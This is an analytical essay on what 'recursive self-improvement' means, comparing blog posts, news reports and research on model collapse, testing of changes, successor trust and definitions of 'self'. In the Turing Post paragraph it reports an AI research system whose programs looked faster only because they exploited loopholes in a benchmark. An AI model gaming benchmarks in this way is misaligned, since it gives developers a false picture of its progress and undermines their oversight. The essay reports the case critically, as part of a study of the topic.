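An AI system's "output" can be a passage of text, a change to a program or a complete new model. The blog post *When AI Builds Itself: Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift* (June 2026), which takes its main title from Anthropic's report, switches between these meanings. It first describes a loop in which a model improves itself and "its output becomes the next model", so the output is a complete new model. It then presents model collapse as the best-demonstrated danger of this loop, but in research on model collapse the outputs are samples that a model generates, such as passages of text.

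The post includes a simulation of collapse in which each generation fits a bell curve to 60 numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve. The simulation has no step for proposing or testing changes.

Testing changes before accepting them affects what the next generation inherits. Suppose that in each round AI agents propose 100 changes to a training program, 60 helpful and 40 harmful, and that tests judge 90% of each group correctly. The system then accepts 54 helpful changes and 4 harmful ones. Without tests, it would accept all 40 harmful changes.

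The example also supports the author's more general warning that the qualities hardest to measure deteriorate first. After ten such rounds, the system contains 40 harmful changes, none of which the tests caught. The post describes research on a framework called SAHOO, in which a model can get better at writing code while becoming less truthful. Most of the useful gains came in the first few rounds. After about five to eight rounds, further improvement increasingly damaged the behavior the developers wanted.

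The post also describes a danger that fits recursive self-improvement better than model collapse does, because it concerns successors. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that builds a successor only after proving that the successor will act safely. A simple proof would assume that whatever the successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent and sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that reasons in the same system as its successor has no simple way to justify trusting it. The author acknowledges that researchers dispute whether this matters for neural networks.

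Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* treats the output as code. It reports that Claude's code becomes part of the systems that train and evaluate later models, and presents this as the central loop of recursive self-improvement, "already running at Anthropic". Using AI output to build the next AI does not imply the collapse a sceptic might expect or the explosion an enthusiast might expect. Programmers have long used one version of a text editor to write the next, and this does not make each new version easier to improve than the last. Business Standard's *Self-improving AI systems are emerging, but not in the way people expected* adds the missing condition, that a self-improving system must test its changes and determine whether they are progress.

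Turing Post's *What is Recursive Self-Improvement?* also describes the "outputs of one generation" of AI as material for creating the next, but its examples clarify what kind of output it means. In one, a research system from the start-up Recursive Superintelligence took part in a race to train a small language model to a set standard. Over two years, people had reduced the time from about 45 minutes to 79.7 seconds. The system reduced it to 77.5 seconds, using changes such as less precise arithmetic. The gain was measured in training time, and the small model did not have to imitate anything the system had written. On a different task, some of the system's programs appeared faster only because they exploited loopholes in the benchmark, so strict correctness checks became part of the loop.

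### "Closed loop"

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) compares an enclosed self-improving system to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. The sound loops between them until it becomes a howl. Suppose each loop makes one pitch 20% stronger and another 10% stronger. After 20 loops, the first is about 38 times its original strength and the second about 7 times, so the first drowns out the second.

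Salvaggio's howl resembles majority-vote training, where the most common answer gains in every round, more than model collapse, where chance largely decides which answers disappear. The models that ended up giving nearly the same answer to every problem produced something very like that howl.

Salvaggio applies the comparison to systems that are "fully enclosed" and have no "capacity for redirection", and it depends mostly on these conditions. His main evidence is a trial in which AI agents built the software for open research questions but kept going when their approach had clearly failed. Those agents ran experiments, so their loop was not enclosed, and they received outside information but used it badly. This is a serious weakness in an AI researcher, but giving the agents more outside information would not necessarily fix it.

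Salvaggio's point about variety is stronger. Many agents today are copies of one model, so a thousand of them may propose the same few ideas. He concludes that recursive improvement needs diverse input, which he says is not impossible to provide. Results from the Darwin Gödel Machine support him, since the system did much better with a varied archive of its own earlier versions than with only the latest working agent. They also show that some of the necessary variety can come from inside a loop.

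In engineering, "closed loop" means almost the opposite of sealed. A heater with a thermostat is a closed-loop system because the room's temperature determines when it switches off, while a heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for an hour however hot the room gets. Turing Post uses the phrase in roughly the engineering sense when it imagines AI research assistants in a "closed-loop experimentation pipeline", where test results guide the next experiment. A reader who takes "closed" to mean sealed will instead picture a system that takes in only its own output, like Salvaggio's microphone.

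Journalists also treat a closed loop as one that runs without people. Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as the ability to build better versions of oneself "without human guidance". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark on a future in which each version of Claude builds the next "without human involvement". Both phrases describe autonomy correctly, but they leave out computing power, data and tests, so a reader can easily conclude, wrongly, that the system needs nothing from outside.

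In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) nearly draws that conclusion. He writes that AI has so far improved only with "external input, such as training data", and contrasts this with future systems that set their own goals and optimise themselves. But the researchers he interviews describe loops that take in a lot of external input. Jeff Clune, a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, compares the algorithms to scientists who run an experiment, look at the data and choose the next one. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, thinks the real gap is verification.

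Heusser makes the same mistake for the opposite purpose. He removes the people from the loop and concludes that no reliable judge is left. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, includes the outside world. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he dismisses the idea of AI "magically" producing better AI, and argues that a self-improving system would have to improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in real-world settings. The testing requirement fits the older definitions well. The hardware requirement is stricter than most of them, since a system could also improve by finding a faster algorithm for its existing chips.

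### "Self"

Sreedhar Potarazu's essay *Recursive Self-Improvement: First, Know What "Self" Means* (September 2026) treats the self as something like a person. Potarazu asks what happens when the thing being improved "takes on its own will", and looks for an answer in Vedanta, an Indian philosophical tradition that asks who we really are. A program can edit its own source code without a will or an identity, but on this reading a machine would need one or the other before it could improve itself. Potarazu also observes that a machine can get better at a task without understanding what "better" means, and that people should ask what counts as better, which amounts to choosing an evaluator, before they ask how to achieve it.

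The Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"), asks the more practical question of where the result of each round is stored. It might be in the training data, the model's weights, the code around the model, the computing infrastructure or the whole research process. The blogger also asks whether "teaching itself" means that a model trains alone or that people build a loop in which it can try things out. Most of the research projects in the article are of the second kind.

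If the self is the model's own text and this text becomes the training data, research on model collapse is most relevant. If it is the system's design, the main question is whether the changes work. If it is the whole company, employees, customers and data centers are all parts of the self, and almost any firm that learns from experience counts as self-improving. Elon Musk said in March that "every successive model is built by the one before it" at his company xAI, according to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, although he added that the process was not yet fully automated. Descriptions like this credit the model with work that people and machines did together.

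### Coding automation sold as recursive self-improvement

Companies can gain from a broad definition of recursive self-improvement. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in August 2026 that firms promoting their technology and people warning about AI both use the term as it suits them. It also cited a May complaint by the technology site TechCrunch that companies had no common standard and were presenting even ordinary coding automation as recursive self-improvement.

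In *Recursive Superintelligence*, GV announced that it was co-leading a $650 million investment in Richard Socher's start-up at a valuation of $4.65 billion. The venture capital firm argues that because AI is code and AI can now write code, "the self-improvement loop can be closed". But a language model also consists of weights, which nobody can write by hand. An AI that can code can edit the training program, but someone or something still has to train a model with it and test the result. Socher made the same argument as GV in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), but with the condition that the loop has to be closed "in a correct way".

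The names of measurements can mislead too. OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 Sol model a score of 57.9% on its RSI Index, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The index covers tasks such as fixing research software, tuning training recipes and running experiments. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) ("How is AI learning to improve itself, step by step?") warns that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or the formula, so the score is neither a pass rate nor the fraction of the way to recursive self-improvement. Even a score of 100% would not by itself show that the model's successor would find the next improvement any easier.

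AIDE², a system from the start-up Weco, is a harder case. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, one agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and the result beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. Weco presented this as the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement, though it claimed only the lowest of three levels. Huxiu reports that the run produced seven successive improvements without supervision, and that the gains carried over to unfamiliar tasks. These results are substantial and were externally evaluated, but nobody has shown that the improved agent was better at improving another agent, so recursion has not been demonstrated.

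The Financial Express reports that Anthropic may soon cross the threshold of recursive self-improvement, but the threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns progress at twice its earlier speed. The newspaper also says that an AI that becomes 10% smarter becomes 10% faster at making itself smarter. It qualifies this with "theoretically" but doesn't mention that each step might be harder than the last.

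Some people who use the term loosely may well believe what they say. *RSI Is the New AGI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's report. A company can sincerely expect recursive self-improvement and still exaggerate what its current coding tools do.

### Has the meaning changed?

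A defender of the popular descriptions could answer that the meanings of words change and that no one has the sole right to define "recursive self-improvement". Heusser points out that Yudkowsky was not thinking of today's language models. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term for cases where "AI systems help train their successors", which is clear and easy to apply. Mint reports that some AI companies count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only full autonomy. Under the broader definition, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is right that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years.

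The broader definition is fine if the conclusions change with it. If the term covers a model that helps engineers write training software, then recursive self-improvement exists, but that is no reason to expect an intelligence explosion. The forecasts that make the subject alarming, or attractive to investors, assume that each round makes the next more effective. Critics' conclusions also depend on the definition. A critic can use the term for a model that learns only from its own text, which is fairly close to Schaul's definition, but the proof that such a model decays does not apply to systems that test their changes.

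The term's current meaning is also unsettled. In June 2026, Anthropic said it had not reached recursive self-improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI, which was automating much of the same work, as seeing "early signs" of it in today's systems. Readers could conclude from these statements that OpenAI was ahead, but the companies may have been using different definitions.

### Four questions to ask

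A reader can avoid most of these confusions by asking four questions about any claim:

- What does each round change?
- What does the system read about itself?
- What comes from outside?
- What judges the result?

In the transcript Willison published of Anthropic's November 2026 presentation to investors, for example, co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that make training more efficient. With a fourfold multiplier, training a model that used to take 100 units of computing takes only 25. Brown says that multipliers build on one another, so two fourfold ones would reduce the 100 units to 6.25. He predicts that Claude will discover them "entirely by itself" and that their number will grow "faster and faster".

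Each round changes the training method. Brown does not say what Claude would read about itself, but it would presumably need the training code and the results of earlier runs. "Entirely by itself" rules out human researchers, but not chips, training data or experiments. To confirm a fourfold multiplier at full size, Anthropic would have to train one model with 100 units and another with 25, or rely on smaller trials that might not predict the result. Brown does not name a test for whether the two models are equally capable. If the test covered only programming, the model trained with 25 units could be worse at everything else.

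Brown is therefore describing a loop whose results are judged from outside the system, so the photocopier objection does not apply. But his phrase "faster and faster" needs separate evidence. If Claude found two multipliers in one quarter, three in the next and four in the one after, it might be getting better at finding them, provided its computing power for experiments stayed the same. It might only be searching more if Anthropic doubled that computing power every quarter.
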